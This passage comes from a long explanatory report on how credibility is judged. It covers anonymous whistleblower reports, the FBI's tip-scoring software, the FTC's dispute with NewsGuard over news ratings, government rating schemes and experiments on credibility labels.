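The US Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures from federal employees, protects the names of people who come to it but does not consider anonymous disclosures. It passes those to the inspector general of the agency concerned. The EU whistleblower directive leaves each member state to decide whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports, but it protects anonymous informants whose employers later identify and punish them.

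California applied the idea to AI companies in SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models that took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must give certain employees a way to report anonymously that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and report to its directors every quarter. The employee must believe "in good faith" that the information shows such a danger. This seems to mean an honest belief, unlike the test of motive that the UK abandoned. The law covers only employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who found the same evidence would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

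Two other changes in 2026 expanded the subjects that whistleblowers can raise but did not change the tests. The UK added sexual harassment to its list in April, and the EU directive began covering breaches of the EU's AI Act in August.

### Anonymous tips to the police

Police have to decide what to do with an anonymous tip within hours or minutes, and the person it accuses may lose their liberty. The US Supreme Court has therefore had to decide how much weight to give an unnamed informant's word. Under its rulings in the 1960s, courts asked two separate questions, how the informant knew and why the police should believe the informant. An anonymous letter usually failed the second, because nobody can vouch for an unknown writer. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983) the Court replaced the two questions with one judgement about all the circumstances, and in three later cases it considered how little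 evidence was enough.

| Case | What the tip said | What police confirmed before acting | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Illinois v. Gates* (1983) | A couple fetched drugs from Florida; she would drive down and he would fly out to bring back the car | He flew to Florida, went to a room in her name and drove north the next morning | Enough for a search warrant |
| *Alabama v. White* (1990) | A woman would drive to a named motel carrying cocaine | She left the right building in the right car and headed for the motel | Enough for a brief stop |
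| *Florida v. J.L.* (2000) | A young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop had a gun | A young man in a plaid shirt was at the bus stop | Not enough |
| *Navarette v. California* (2014) | A pickup truck had just run the caller off the road | The truck was where the caller's account implied | Enough for a brief stop |

The Court agreed that the letter in *Gates* was not enough by itself. But police confirmed much of what it predicted about the couple's odd travel plans, and a stranger who could forecast those plans probably had inside knowledge of their business. The letter did not have to be right in every detail. It said that the wife would fly home, but she came back in the car, which had about 350 pounds of marijuana in the boot.

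The caller in *Florida v. J.L.* was also right, since the boy did have a gun. The Court still ruled unanimously that the police should not have searched him. Anyone who could see the bus stop could have described his shirt, and a tip has to be "reliable in its assertion of illegality" as well as in its description of a person. Finding the gun could not make up for what the police hadn't known before the search.

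The Court itself called *Alabama v. White* a "close case". In his dissent, Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out that a neighbour with a grudge could have known the woman's usual journey. The Court split five to four in *Navarette v. California*. The majority trusted the caller because she had seen the driving herself, reported it at once and used 911, which can trace callers and so discourages liars. Justice Antonin Scalia objected that officers had followed the truck for about five minutes and seen nothing wrong with the driving.

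Editors and rating companies don't have to follow these rulings, which govern the police, but the reasoning also applies to the nurse's case. An unsigned letter that correctly named the ward, its manager and its visiting hours would resemble the tip about the plaid shirt, since any visitor knows those things. A letter that correctly stated a death total before the hospital had circulated it would be more like the one in *Gates*. Even that letter would show only that the writer had access to the figures, and the accusation that the hospital had hidden them would need separate evidence.

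### How often anonymous reports prove right

The largest collection of figures on anonymous reports comes from NAVEX, which sells hotlines and the software behind them. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) draws on 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. At the median organisation, 55 per cent of reports were anonymous. Safecall (2026), another hotline company, gives 56 per cent for its own cases. The median organisation in NAVEX's data substantiated (found correct or partly correct) 34 per cent of its anonymous reports and 50 per cent of its named ones.

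Anonymity is a poor reason to dismiss a report, even though sixteen points is a real difference. An organisation that matched all three medians and reached a finding on 100 reports would confirm about 19 anonymous ones and 22 or 23 named ones. If it ignored the anonymous reports, it would miss nearly half of the cases it would otherwise confirm.

Some of the gap probably comes from what people report anonymously. Only 8 per cent of reports about data privacy were anonymous, and investigators confirmed 74 per cent of all data privacy reports. For reports of an imminent threat to people, animals or property, the figures were 7 and 83 per cent. People withheld their names much more often when reporting on human rights (54 per cent) and unfair competition (52 per cent), where investigators confirmed only 38 and 33 per cent of reports. A lost laptop is easier to verify than a price-fixing deal,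 whether or not the informant gives a name. The method of reporting also complicates the comparison. The typical organisation received 71 per cent of its web reports anonymously, against 50 per cent of its hotline calls, yet it confirmed a larger share of the web reports (39 per cent against 33).

Other features of the data could make the gap look larger or smaller than it is. NAVEX leaves out cases that investigators closed for lack of information. If anonymous reports are closed this way more often, as seems likely, the true gap is wider. But an investigator who expects an anonymous report to be baseless may also give up sooner, which would make anonymous reports look worse than they are. The employer decides what counts as substantiated, and an unsubstantiated report may still be true. The 55 per cent figure also weights small and large firms equally. When NAVEX pooled the reports of all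 its customers, named reports outnumbered anonymous ones in 21 of 24 subject categories.

Many reporting systems give anonymous informants a code they can use to log in again, read the investigator's questions and reply. In 2025, 31 per cent of anonymous reporters at the median organisation returned at least once, up from 26 per cent the year before. More than two-thirds therefore gave investigators nothing beyond their first report.

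*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded their own employers. A tip first exposed 43 per cent of them, almost three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Of these tips, 14 per cent were anonymous, so anonymous tips first exposed roughly 6 per cent of all the cases. Companies with a hotline or similar channel lost a median of $100,000 and caught the fraud after 11 months, compared with $150,000 and 17 months at those without one. Companies that set up hotlines may simply be better run, which could explain the difference.

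ACFE's share of anonymous tips is much lower than NAVEX's share of anonymous reports, partly because the two count different things. Most NAVEX reports are not about fraud, and nearly half concern workplace conduct. Many informants in ACFE's cases spoke directly to someone they knew, most often a supervisor. ACFE also asked investigators only about frauds they had investigated, so its figures don't measure how many tips were false or how many true ones nobody followed up.

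### What auditors do with an anonymous allegation

Researchers can isolate the effect of a missing name by giving different people the same allegation with and without one. The best-known experiment of this kind can no longer be used as evidence. Hunton and Rose (2011), in *Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats*, reported that 83 members of company audit committees found an allegation of false accounting by executives less credible, and assigned fewer resources to investigating it, when it came through an anonymous channel. The paper warned that the channels Congress had ordered in 2002 might therefore fail.

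The journal retracted the paper in 2015. James Hunton had collected the data, and his university had found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies without his co-authors' knowledge. He did not respond when asked to support the figures in this one. His co-author, Jacob Rose, told Retraction Watch (*Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction*, 2015) that he had asked for the retraction after reading the university's report. Nobody has shown that the result is false, but it is not reliable evidence, and older reviews of whistleblowing may still cite it.

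Better evidence comes from experiments with the people who run companies' internal audit departments. Guthrie adapted the same scenario for 47 chief audit executives and 47 of their deputies, who had an average of 13 years' experience. Each read a case in which a whistleblower alleged fraudulent financial reporting. Some were told the report was anonymous and others that it was not. Some also read that the culprits had exploited serious weaknesses in controls the auditors had already evaluated, which would embarrass the auditors, while others read that the culprits had evaded the controls. The participants rated the report's credibility and decided how much to spend on investigating it.

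The auditors gave the anonymous report a lower rating but did not assign it significantly fewer resources. Their comments suggested that they had deliberately set aside their doubts and meant to investigate fully. *Chief Audit Executives’ Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations* (Guthrie, Norman and Rose, 2012) used a very similar design, probably with much the same group, and again found that the 79 audit executives and deputies considered anonymous reports significantly less credible. They also doubted reports that implicated their own work, yet assigned more resources to investigating them.

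A trained investigator can therefore distrust a source and still check the claim. *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* also found that investigators allocated similar resources to anonymous and identified reports, and it supports letting investigators and informants exchange messages. In another experiment, however, experienced healthcare investigators found an anonymous allegation of billing fraud less convincing and were less inclined to follow it up. All of these participants were responding to an invented case, and a busy office with a small budget may do worse.

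A chief auditor can write "doubtful, but investigate", which keeps the judgment of credibility separate from the decision to investigate. An automated score can easily merge the two. If software shows staff the highest-scoring reports first, or hides those below a cutoff, reports judged less credible get less attention.

### Software that sorts tips

The argument for sorting tips is that agencies receive so many. The FBI received an average of 4,300 calls and electronic tips a day in 2024, according to The Washington Times (2024). In the SEC's 2024 financial year, two people sent more than 14,000 of its roughly 25,000 whistleblower tips. Stronger protection for informants can increase the number of tips. In a laboratory experiment by Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018, *Whistleblower Protection*), protecting informants produced more reports, but claims without merit weakened prosecutors'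 incentive to investigate, which reduced the intended deterrent effect. A tool that finds the serious tips quickly could help honest informants most.

The FBI has used software to score tips for years. The US Department of Justice described it in a 2023 inventory of its AI systems as "Complaint lead value probability". The software analyzes the text of electronic tips and summaries of phone calls, and estimates the probability that each tip has "lead value", for example because staff would refer it to another agency, open a record in the bureau's threat-tracking system or find a threat to someone's life in it. According to an earlier Department of Justice entry, humans review the highest-scoring tips first.

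Because the developers trained the software on past reviewers' decisions, the score predicts what FBI staff would do with a tip, which is different from the chance that the tip is true. A dull but accurate report of faked hospital statistics might score low because earlier reviewers seldom acted on such reports. If those reviewers also tended to pass over callers who wouldn't give a name, the software could learn to score such tips lower from phrases such as "I'd rather not say who I am", even without a separate field for anonymity. The same problem affects rumour detectors trained on official verdicts.

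FBI officials say that a person assesses every tip. But according to the 2023 inventory, the bureau receives too many social media posts to read, so only those scoring above a threshold reach the system for review. Both statements can be true if the bureau doesn't count the discarded posts as tips, but someone who reported a crime in a post would not know whether it counted.

The bureau has published little else. FedScoop's *The FBI is using AI to mine threat tips* describes records that the news site obtained through a public records request, in which a section on "scores" was blacked out. In a September 2019 email, an FBI computer specialist discussed two tips that "would have been closed in the new workflow" and warned colleagues that there would "undoubtedly be cases like this" once the system was live. On its 2024 *AI Inventory* page, the Department of Justice says it withheld some information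 as sensitive to law enforcement. The public does not know the threshold, the error rate, or whether tips from people who give a name score higher. Some secrecy is justified, since a hoaxer who knew which words raised the score would use them.

The system now depends more on AI. FBI Director Kash Patel wrote in May 2026 that AI tools transcribe each call, draft a summary and compare it with other complaints, and that every tip receives a lead value, according to the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026). If the score still depends on the summary, a detail the software leaves out cannot raise it. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reported that the bureau had approved 139 uses of AI but listed only 50 in its public inventory. By January the bureau had completed none of the required risk checks for the nine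 deployed uses it classed as high-impact, and the Justice Department then missed the April deadline for completing them.

Companies' hotlines are moving in the same direction. NAVEX suggests that AI tools, which analyse a case before a person validates the result, may be one reason why the median time to close a case rose from 21 days to 28 in 2025. It does not specify there what the tools score. An employee who submits an anonymous complaint online generally cannot find out whether or how software ranked it.

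### The legal tests compared with a score

Lawmakers and judges set different thresholds for different decisions. Informants keep legal protection if they reasonably believe they are reporting wrongdoing. The Office of Special Counsel requires an agency to investigate if there is a "substantial likelihood" that the disclosure shows wrongdoing. Police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly, and a fair probability of finding evidence to get a search warrant. By contrast, a credibility score is usually a single number that advertisers, search engines and chatbots use for many different decisions.

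The burden of proof differs as well. In a US retaliation case, the whistleblower has to show a reasonable belief and a link to the punishment, and the employer, which holds most of the records, has to prove the rest to a high standard. NewsGuard's standard for calling a claim false is similar, whereas Objection put the burden on the reporter. But company investigators confirmed only 16 per cent of retaliation complaints in NAVEX's data, so even an employee with a strong legal position may have to go to court to get a remedy.

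Legislators have mostly tried not to treat anonymity as a sign of untrustworthiness. An informant can stay anonymous to the SEC without the report counting for less, because a lawyer has checked the informant's identity. Rating companies rarely have such an intermediary, so an exile outlet loses points for its secrecy even if someone reliable could vouch for its staff. The law does sometimes use track records. The SEC can permanently bar someone from its reward programme after three frivolous applications, but it must first warn the applicant and allow a withdrawal. Having no record doesn't count against an SEC applicant, but it puts a new outlet at a disadvantage with Media Bias/Fact Check.

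Informants have limited rights of appeal. A US federal employee who suffers retaliation can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent tribunal, and then to a federal appeals court. But an informant can seldom challenge an agency's decision not to pursue a report, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should generally not review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. The practical remedy is to try someone else, such as another regulator, a member of Congress or a newspaper. The EU directive also gives rights to the people an informant accuses, including the presumption of innocence and access to their file.

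A publisher can object to its rating, as the BMJ did to Meta, but the nurse cannot, because the rating applies to the website. If the FBI's software gave the nurse's tip a low score, the nurse would not know about it and so could not contest it.

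## Who controls the ratings, and have governments interfered with them?

Private companies and non-profits control most credibility ratings, but governments have paid some raters, investigated others and issued ratings of their own. Critics accuse US officials of using raters against dissenting outlets, but they have found better evidence that officials funded raters than that they controlled them. There is stronger evidence that officials have tried to weaken NewsGuard, a rater whose scores they disliked. A federal appeals court heard NewsGuard's case about this in October 2026.

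### Public money and dissenting outlets

Consortium News, an American site founded in 1995 by the investigative reporter Robert Parry, often criticises US foreign policy. NewsGuard gave it a low score, partly over articles that described the 2014 change of government in Ukraine as a US-backed coup. In 2023 the site's publisher sued NewsGuard and the US government. The publisher noted that the Pentagon had awarded NewsGuard about $750,000 in 2021, and argued that the company was acting for the government when it gave a critic a low score. The First Amendment claim depended on that link, because the amendment, which protects free speech, restrains only the government. The publisher also complained that NewsGuard had objected to six articles but attached its warning to more than 20,000 articles and videos.

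A federal judge in New York dismissed the suit in March 2025. The judge treated the ratings as protected editorial opinion and compared them to a newspaper's editorial section, according to NewsGuard's later complaint against the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law.

Nobody disputed that the Pentagon contract existed. NewsGuard said the Pentagon had bought access to its catalogue of false claims to trace foreign propaganda, and that this had nothing to do with scoring news sites. Consortium News did not prove that any official had asked for its low score or even known of it. The case never reached a trial, so the ruling did not establish that none had. In practice, the ruling makes it hard for publishers to sue over a score, though they may still be able to sue over a false statement of fact in the written label.

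Critics have a stronger case against the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a British non-profit that rates how likely news sites are to spread disinformation and licenses a blocklist to advertising companies. In December 2022 it named the ten US outlets it considered riskiest. Most were conservative, including Newsmax and the New York Post, and one was the libertarian magazine Reason. GDI faulted Reason largely for not publishing policies on matters such as fact-checking and corrections, but the lack of published policies is weak evidence of inaccuracy.

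In early 2023 the Washington Examiner reported that the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, had given GDI $100,000. The National Endowment for Democracy, a foundation funded by Congress, had given several hundred thousand dollars more, but soon ended its support. Both funders said they had paid for work outside the United States. The Daily Wire, The Federalist and the state of Texas sued the State Department that December. In May 2024 a judge let the case proceed, which meant only that the allegations were plausible enough to examine. The center's funding for NewsGuard was a $25,000 prize in a 2020 contest.

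The British government gave GDI more, about £2.6 million up to 2023. In 2024 UnHerd, a British opinion site, discovered that it was on the blocklist and reported that it was earning a small fraction of the advertising revenue normal for its readership. GDI objected to UnHerd's articles on transgender issues, several of them by well-known feminist writers. Clare Melford, who helped found GDI, had said publicly that accurate material could count as disinformation if it was harmful enough. So a publicly funded organisation was helping to cut a site's income because of its opinions, without having to show that anything the site had published was false. Nobody has shown that British officials chose UnHerd or any other site on the list, but a government that pays for a blocklist bears some responsibility for its rules.

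### The FTC's demand and the merger condition

In November 2024, Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, wrote on X that GDI and NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" that might break antitrust law. In the same post he wrote that no government agency should police speech. President Trump made him chairman of the FTC in January 2025.

On 20 May 2025 the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. Its 31 requests covered everything since the company's founding in 2018, including financial records, customers' names and, by NewsGuard's reading, reporters' notes. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages. It says its legal bills came to nearly 30 per cent of the revenue from the advertising service under investigation, and that this service has less than 0.1 per cent of its market.

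The next month the FTC agreed to let Omnicom, a large advertising group, buy its rival Interpublic, on the condition that the merged company not steer its clients' spending according to publishers' political or ideological viewpoints. NewsGuard thought this wording did not affect it, because it scores journalistic practice and not politics.

Newsmax, a conservative television network and website, agreed and wanted the wording changed. NewsGuard rates Newsmax well below Fox News, National Review and the Washington Times, which compete with it for advertisers. Newsmax had been attacking NewsGuard on air since 2022 and had urged Republicans in Congress to investigate it. Newsmax mentioned NewsGuard more than a dozen times in its 14-page letter to the FTC and posted messages on X addressed to Ferguson.

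Newsmax's low score has some independent support. In 2025 a Delaware judge ruled that the network had broadcast false and defamatory statements about the voting machine maker Dominion after the 2020 election, and Newsmax later agreed to pay Dominion $67 million.

In September 2025 the FTC rewrote the condition so that "political or ideological viewpoints" included views on "the veracity of news reporting" and on "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics", which closely describes NewsGuard's product. The FTC said it was responding to public comments. NewsGuard says the only comments asking for such a change came from Newsmax and groups that Newsmax funds, but the FTC also lists one from GB News, a British broadcaster. One long-standing client then told NewsGuard that it would not renew its contract, citing "recent developments".

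### The lawsuit and the settlements

NewsGuard asked the FTC in January 2026 to cancel the demand for records. On 6 February it sued the agency in Washington, represented by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group. In March, the FTC refused to cancel the demand.

On 15 April the FTC and eight states sued three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, and settled with them the same day. The three neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing, according to Campaign Asia's *FTC settles alleged boycott and ‘unlawful collusion’ between WPP, Publicis and Dentsu*. The next day the FTC withdrew its demand to NewsGuard, telling the court that the settlement meant it no longer needed the records. NewsGuard replied that the settlement made matters worse because it bound three more of its potential customers to terms like Omnicom's.

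Judge Dabney Friedrich then refused NewsGuard an injunction. According to a NewsGuard lawyer quoted in U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, she found that the company had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment could not repair. NewsGuard was free to ask again but appealed at once. Havas, the last of the six big advertising groups, later accepted a similar order, which the FTC says a court has approved.

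The federal appeals court in Washington heard the appeal on 6 October. The judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the kind of harm the company had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

GDI has faced pressure too. The FTC sent it a demand with 29 requests, and in December 2025 the State Department barred Melford and four other Europeans from entering the United States, accusing them of promoting censorship.

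### Collusion or punishment

The FTC's case rests on an ordinary rule of competition law. An advertising agency may decide by itself that a website is unsuitable for its clients, but competing agencies may not agree to avoid the same sites, because they would then have no reason to offer clients a cheaper or more precise filter. The FTC's *Complaint* (2026) against Dentsu, WPP and Publicis alleges that six big agency groups made such an agreement from 2018 onwards through two trade bodies, setting a common "Brand Safety Floor". Sites that carried "misinformation" fell below the floor and risked losing their advertising. The six groups handled about $81 billion, or 52 per cent, of the $155 billion that agencies spent on US media in 2023, so exclusion could ruin a site.

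The FTC's evidence for this includes a trade-body paper that praised ad agencies because they "collaborate not compete" on brand safety, and another that repeated the line from the film *Fight Club* that nobody talks about Fight Club. According to PPC Land's *FTC sues WPP, Publicis and Dentsu over brand safety collusion*, Interpublic told its rivals in 2022 that it used NewsGuard to avoid any site that "scores red", and Publicis told them that its global exclusion list could draw on NewsGuard's data.

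These documents suggest that rivals discussed how they chose sites, but the evidence has not been tested at trial. In March 2026 a court dismissed a separate suit in which X accused advertisers of an illegal boycott through one of the same trade bodies. The FTC has not sued NewsGuard, and selling the same list to several rivals does not by itself mean that they agreed with one another to use it.

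NewsGuard argues that the FTC is punishing it for its opinions. To win this claim, a company must show that its speech was protected, that the government took action that would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech was the reason for the action. NewsGuard relies heavily on Ferguson's words. In April 2025, he described how regulators can audit, investigate and run up costs until "the path of least resistance is: 'Do what we say'". The company also argues that the First Amendment would protect its ratings even if they were biased.

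Ferguson answered for the FTC in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*. He wrote that 17 organisations had received demands and that most had published nothing like NewsGuard's ratings, so the ratings could not have been the reason for the demands. He called his public remarks a normal statement of enforcement priorities. He added that NewsGuard had not changed anything it published because of the demand it received, and that the changes to the Omnicom condition came months after that demand and could not have caused it.

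The last argument fails because a later act can still be evidence of an earlier motive. The argument about the 17 demands is better, but one of the other recipients was Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media and had reported that advertisements on X were appearing beside antisemitic posts. A federal judge blocked the demand to Media Matters in August 2025, calling the case "a straightforward First Amendment violation". That October the D.C. Circuit (2025), which also heard NewsGuard's case, refused to lift the block while the FTC appealed. The majority wrote that the demand did not identify any law that Media Matters might have broken, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, though the judges left the FTC a chance to prove that it had other reasons.

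The agreements with the advertising groups are harder to explain as a cure for collusion. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to Dentsu US, Inc* (2026) forbids Dentsu to agree with other agencies on which news publishers to avoid. That ban alone would stop the conduct the FTC complains of, but the order also forbids Dentsu, even when acting alone, to choose sites based on their "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" set by a third party. If the problem was that agencies had stopped competing on safety, barring each of them from choosing to offer such a filter seems an odd way to restore competition.

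The order, which lasts ten years, lets Dentsu use a list based on NewsGuard's scores if a client expressly asks for one, but Dentsu may not offer that client's list to another client. Large companies with their own advertising staff can still exclude unreliable sites, but small ones that rely on their agency's judgement will probably never think to ask. Dentsu must also report how often each publisher appears on the exclusion lists that clients request on political grounds, so the FTC will see which outlets advertisers avoid.

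The exile outlet would benefit even if it scored 52, because these agencies can no longer drop it by default over a rater's standards. A propaganda site with a similar score seems to get the same protection, unless a client objects, the content is fraudulent, or another law, such as a sanctions law, applies.

### Governments that rate sources themselves

Some governments judge sources directly. The consequences range from a ban on republication to embarrassment.

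| Rating | Who decides | What a low rating brings |
|---|---|---|
| China's list of approved news sources | The Cyberspace Administration, the state internet regulator | Other sites may not republish the outlet's news |
| China's test of AI training data | The developer, under a government standard | The developer may not train on the source |
| India's fact-checking unit (struck down in 2024) | The central government | Platforms that kept the post up risked losing legal protection |
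| The White House's media bias page | The president's staff | Public naming of the outlet, and sometimes the reporter |

China's internet regulator keeps a list of outlets whose stories news sites may legally reprint. The October 2021 update named 1,358 outlets, almost four times as many as the previous version, and most were state or Communist Party media or government bodies. The regulator dropped Caixin, a business magazine known for investigations. Caixin could still publish, but news sites could no longer legally reprint its stories. The list does not give reasons, so readers cannot tell whether the regulator doubted Caixin's accuracy or disliked its independence.

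The rules for AI extend this to chatbots' training data. Under a standard that a government technical committee issued in 2024, developers must sample each source before training on it, and may not use the source if more than 5 per cent of its content is "illegal or harmful". The banned categories include violence and fraud, but also content that damages the country's image or undermines national unity. If 60 of a site's 1,000 articles reported on protests that the censors regard as harmful, the site would fail at 6 per cent, and developers could not use the other 940 articles either. Reports of a hidden death toll at a public hospital could easily push a site over the limit.

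India tried to rate claims instead of outlets. Rules from April 2023 let the central government appoint a unit to identify false or misleading online content about its own business. Platforms that ignored the unit risked losing their immunity from lawsuits over what users post, so most would probably have taken down content it flagged. Kunal Kamra, a comedian who mocks politicians, and the Editors Guild of India challenged the rules in court. Two Bombay High Court judges split on the case in January 2024. The government named its unit in March, and the Supreme Court suspended it a day later. In September a third High Court judge sided with Kamra, finding that the rules violated the rights to equality and free speech and that words such as "misleading" were too vague. The government's press office still labels posts as fake, but platforms have no legal duty to act on the labels.

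The Indian rules would have let the body accused of wrongdoing decide whether the accusation was true, which is also the defect in the nurse's case. The government argued that it knows the facts about its own work best. It often does, for example when a hoaxer invents a tax or a bank holiday, but it can publish a correction without any power over platforms.

The White House started a page criticising news coverage in November 2025, headed "Misleading. Biased. Exposed." It named the Boston Globe, CBS News and The Independent as its first "media offenders", and listed individual stories, some with their reporters' names, under labels such as "lie" and "omission of context". The page has no published criteria, scores or appeal process, and the people who run it are rating coverage of themselves. A listing has no legal effect, but news organisations that depend on access to the White House have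 reason to take it seriously. The White House decides who enters its briefing room, and in February 2025 it barred the Associated Press from some events for continuing to call the Gulf of Mexico by that name.

### Are private ratings politically biased?

Conservative US outlets score lower on average. The Media Research Center, a conservative group, reported in 2021 that NewsGuard gave outlets on the left an average of 93 points and outlets on the right 66. NewsGuard counters that some conservative outlets score higher than liberal ones, such as Fox News over MSNBC, the Washington Examiner over the Daily Beast, and the Daily Caller over Daily Kos. Within a few months, one advocacy group accused the company of bias against conservatives and another of bias in their favour.

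None of this evidence shows whether the ratings are biased. A company can choose flattering pairs, and complaints from both sides do not prove that a rater is fair, since it could be wrong about both. The 27-point gap in averages is real, but either biased raters or a difference in accuracy between the two groups of outlets could produce it. Distinguishing between these explanations requires measuring the outlets' accuracy independently of the raters.

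*Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (2024), by Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues, followed some 9,000 politically active Twitter users around the 2020 US election. Accounts that had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were later suspended 4.4 times as often as accounts that had shared a pro-Biden one. The pro-Trump accounts had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, so the difference in suspensions doesn't necessarily mean Twitter was biased. They had shared more of these links whether experts, politically balanced groups of ordinary people, or even Republicans alone rated the sites.

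Republicans have little reason to be prejudiced against conservative sites, so the result is good evidence that part of the gap reflects quality. However, ordinary people tend to distrust sites they have never heard of, which would lower the ratings of obscure conservative sites whether or not they were accurate. The study also compared what users shared and did not audit the scores of particular outlets. But Lühring and colleagues found no bias against conservative outlets in NewsGuard's database, and Lin and colleagues found that six sets of raters with different methods broadly agreed.

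Differences in accuracy probably explain much of the gap, but smaller biases probably remain. For example, NewsGuard's 21 mistaken labels on the laboratory-leak theory mostly affected sites that doubted the prevailing expert view. Raters also choose which false claims to catalogue, and a team that closely follows health and election hoaxes may catch more errors on the right than a team that follows exaggerated claims about nuclear power.

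A rater could also treat Democrats and Republicans fairly and still be hard on outlets that challenge what both parties believe. Comparing the average scores of liberal and conservative sites would not reveal this. Consortium News leans left, but its dispute with NewsGuard was over foreign policy on which most Democrats and Republicans agreed.

### Who may accredit independent creators

The same dispute over credibility is now extending from outlets to individuals. More than half of US adults get news from social media at least sometimes, and many of the people who supply it never worked in a newsroom. The Democratic National Committee, which runs the party's presidential debates, has said it will include creators and influencers in the 2028 contest. The first debates are due in June and July 2027, so the party will soon have to decide who counts as credible.

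In *Everyone will try to credential news creators in 2027. Nobody should*, Liz Kelly Nelson (2026), founder of Project C, an organisation for independent journalists, argues against any official badge. She thinks governments and parties would use one to exclude critics, and cites the Trump administration's treatment of reporters at the White House and the Pentagon. In October 2025 most of the Pentagon's press corps gave up their passes rather than accept new rules under which they could lose access for seeking unauthorised information from staff. Reporters who depend on leaks could hardly accept such rules. Nelson does not trust technology companies to decide who gets a badge either, nor established newsrooms, which still tend to dismiss creators as outsiders.

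Nelson proposes four questions that anyone can put to a creator or a newspaper: who pays for the work, where its maker stands politically, how the maker knows what is claimed, and what happens after a mistake. She accepts bias if the maker is open about it. The third question also covers how the maker uses anonymous sources, so a creator who interviewed the nurse could pass by explaining what the nurse saw and how the creator checked it. Nelson doesn't want to award a checkmark at the end, because the answers change over time.

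The four questions work better for a reader than for an institution that has to say yes or no. A party that invites ten creators to a debate has in effect accredited them, and it can use these reasonable questions to hide a political choice. The question about money also counts against people who have good reasons not to answer, such as an exile broadcaster who can't discuss donors in public because they still have family at home.

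## Do ratings change what people read, or deter people from speaking out?

Credibility labels barely change what most people read, although they make people less willing to share false headlines. Scores built into a platform's ranking can shrink an outlet's audience without readers noticing, but platforms have published little about by how much. No study appears to have directly tested whether scores deter whistleblowers. The indirect evidence comes from research on why people report wrongdoing and when they censor themselves.

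### Three weeks with NewsGuard's labels

The best evidence on labels comes from a field experiment in the summer of 2020, reported in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022). The researchers recruited American adults through the polling company YouGov and offered a randomly chosen group an incentive to install NewsGuard's browser extension, which put a green shield beside links to sites that scored 60 or more and a red one beside links to lower-scoring sites. Of those offered the incentive, 95 per cent installed the extension, and 80 per cent also had it running in the last week. Surveys before and after were completed by 3,337 people. YouGov also recorded which websites 968 of them visited, so the researchers did not have to rely on people's memories of what they had read.

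On average, the labels made no measurable difference. People with the extension visited unreliable sites about as often as people without it, and the average score of the news they read was about the same. The estimated effects were all smaller than 0.08 standard deviations, which is tiny compared with the ordinary differences between people. The labels also did not change trust in the media or belief in ten widely shared statements about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement, six of them false and four true.

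Most participants had little room to improve. More than 65 per cent had visited no unreliable news sites in the weeks before the experiment, and the news that participants read had an average score of 87.6. They probably also saw few labels, since the median participant spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages.

The worst tenth of participants' news diets did seem to improve. The average score of the news these people read rose by 5.4 per cent while the extension worked, and by 8.6 per cent in the two weeks after 1 July, when NewsGuard began charging for it and the shields stopped showing ratings. Aslett and colleagues suggest that people had gradually learned which sites to avoid. But they had not planned this comparison in advance, and it covers fewer than 100 of the 968 participants, so the result is tentative. The extension now costs $4.95 a month, according to NewsGuard,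 and people who read a lot of hoaxes seem unlikely to pay for it.

### Star ratings on headlines

Labels have a clearer effect on what people say they would share. *Displaying News Source Trustworthiness Ratings Reduces Sharing Intentions for False News Posts* (Celadin, Capraro and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,627 Americans saw 24 real headlines laid out like Facebook posts, half of them false. For some participants, half of the headlines carried a rating of the outlet from one to five stars. The ratings came from either eight professional fact-checkers or 970 members of the public.

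The fact-checkers' stars lowered people's willingness to share false headlines by 0.084 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the public's stars lowered it by 0.042. Neither changed people's willingness to share true headlines. Participants also became less willing to share false headlines that had no stars, probably because seeing stars on other headlines made them think about quality.

The experiment did not test the hardest case, a true story with a low rating, which limits the apparent good news for honest outlets. Every true headline came from an outlet that fact-checkers considered highly reliable, and every false one came from a site known for fabrication or gross distortion. The nurse's story would be a true headline from a site with a low rating or none. Celadin and colleagues warn that crowds may penalise new or niche outlets, and suggest showing little-known outlets without ratings.

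Other controlled experiments also found effects. In *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment*, people using a simulated social feed believed more true claims and fewer false ones when posts carried credibility badges, and they liked and shared fewer false posts. A respected source can also make a falsehood more convincing. In one experiment in *The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility*, participants rated the reliability of false headlines at 3.94 on average when they came from fictitious credible sources, and 2.43 when they came from fictitious sources without credibility. Participants given a high score for the ministry might therefore have found even a false denial more believable.

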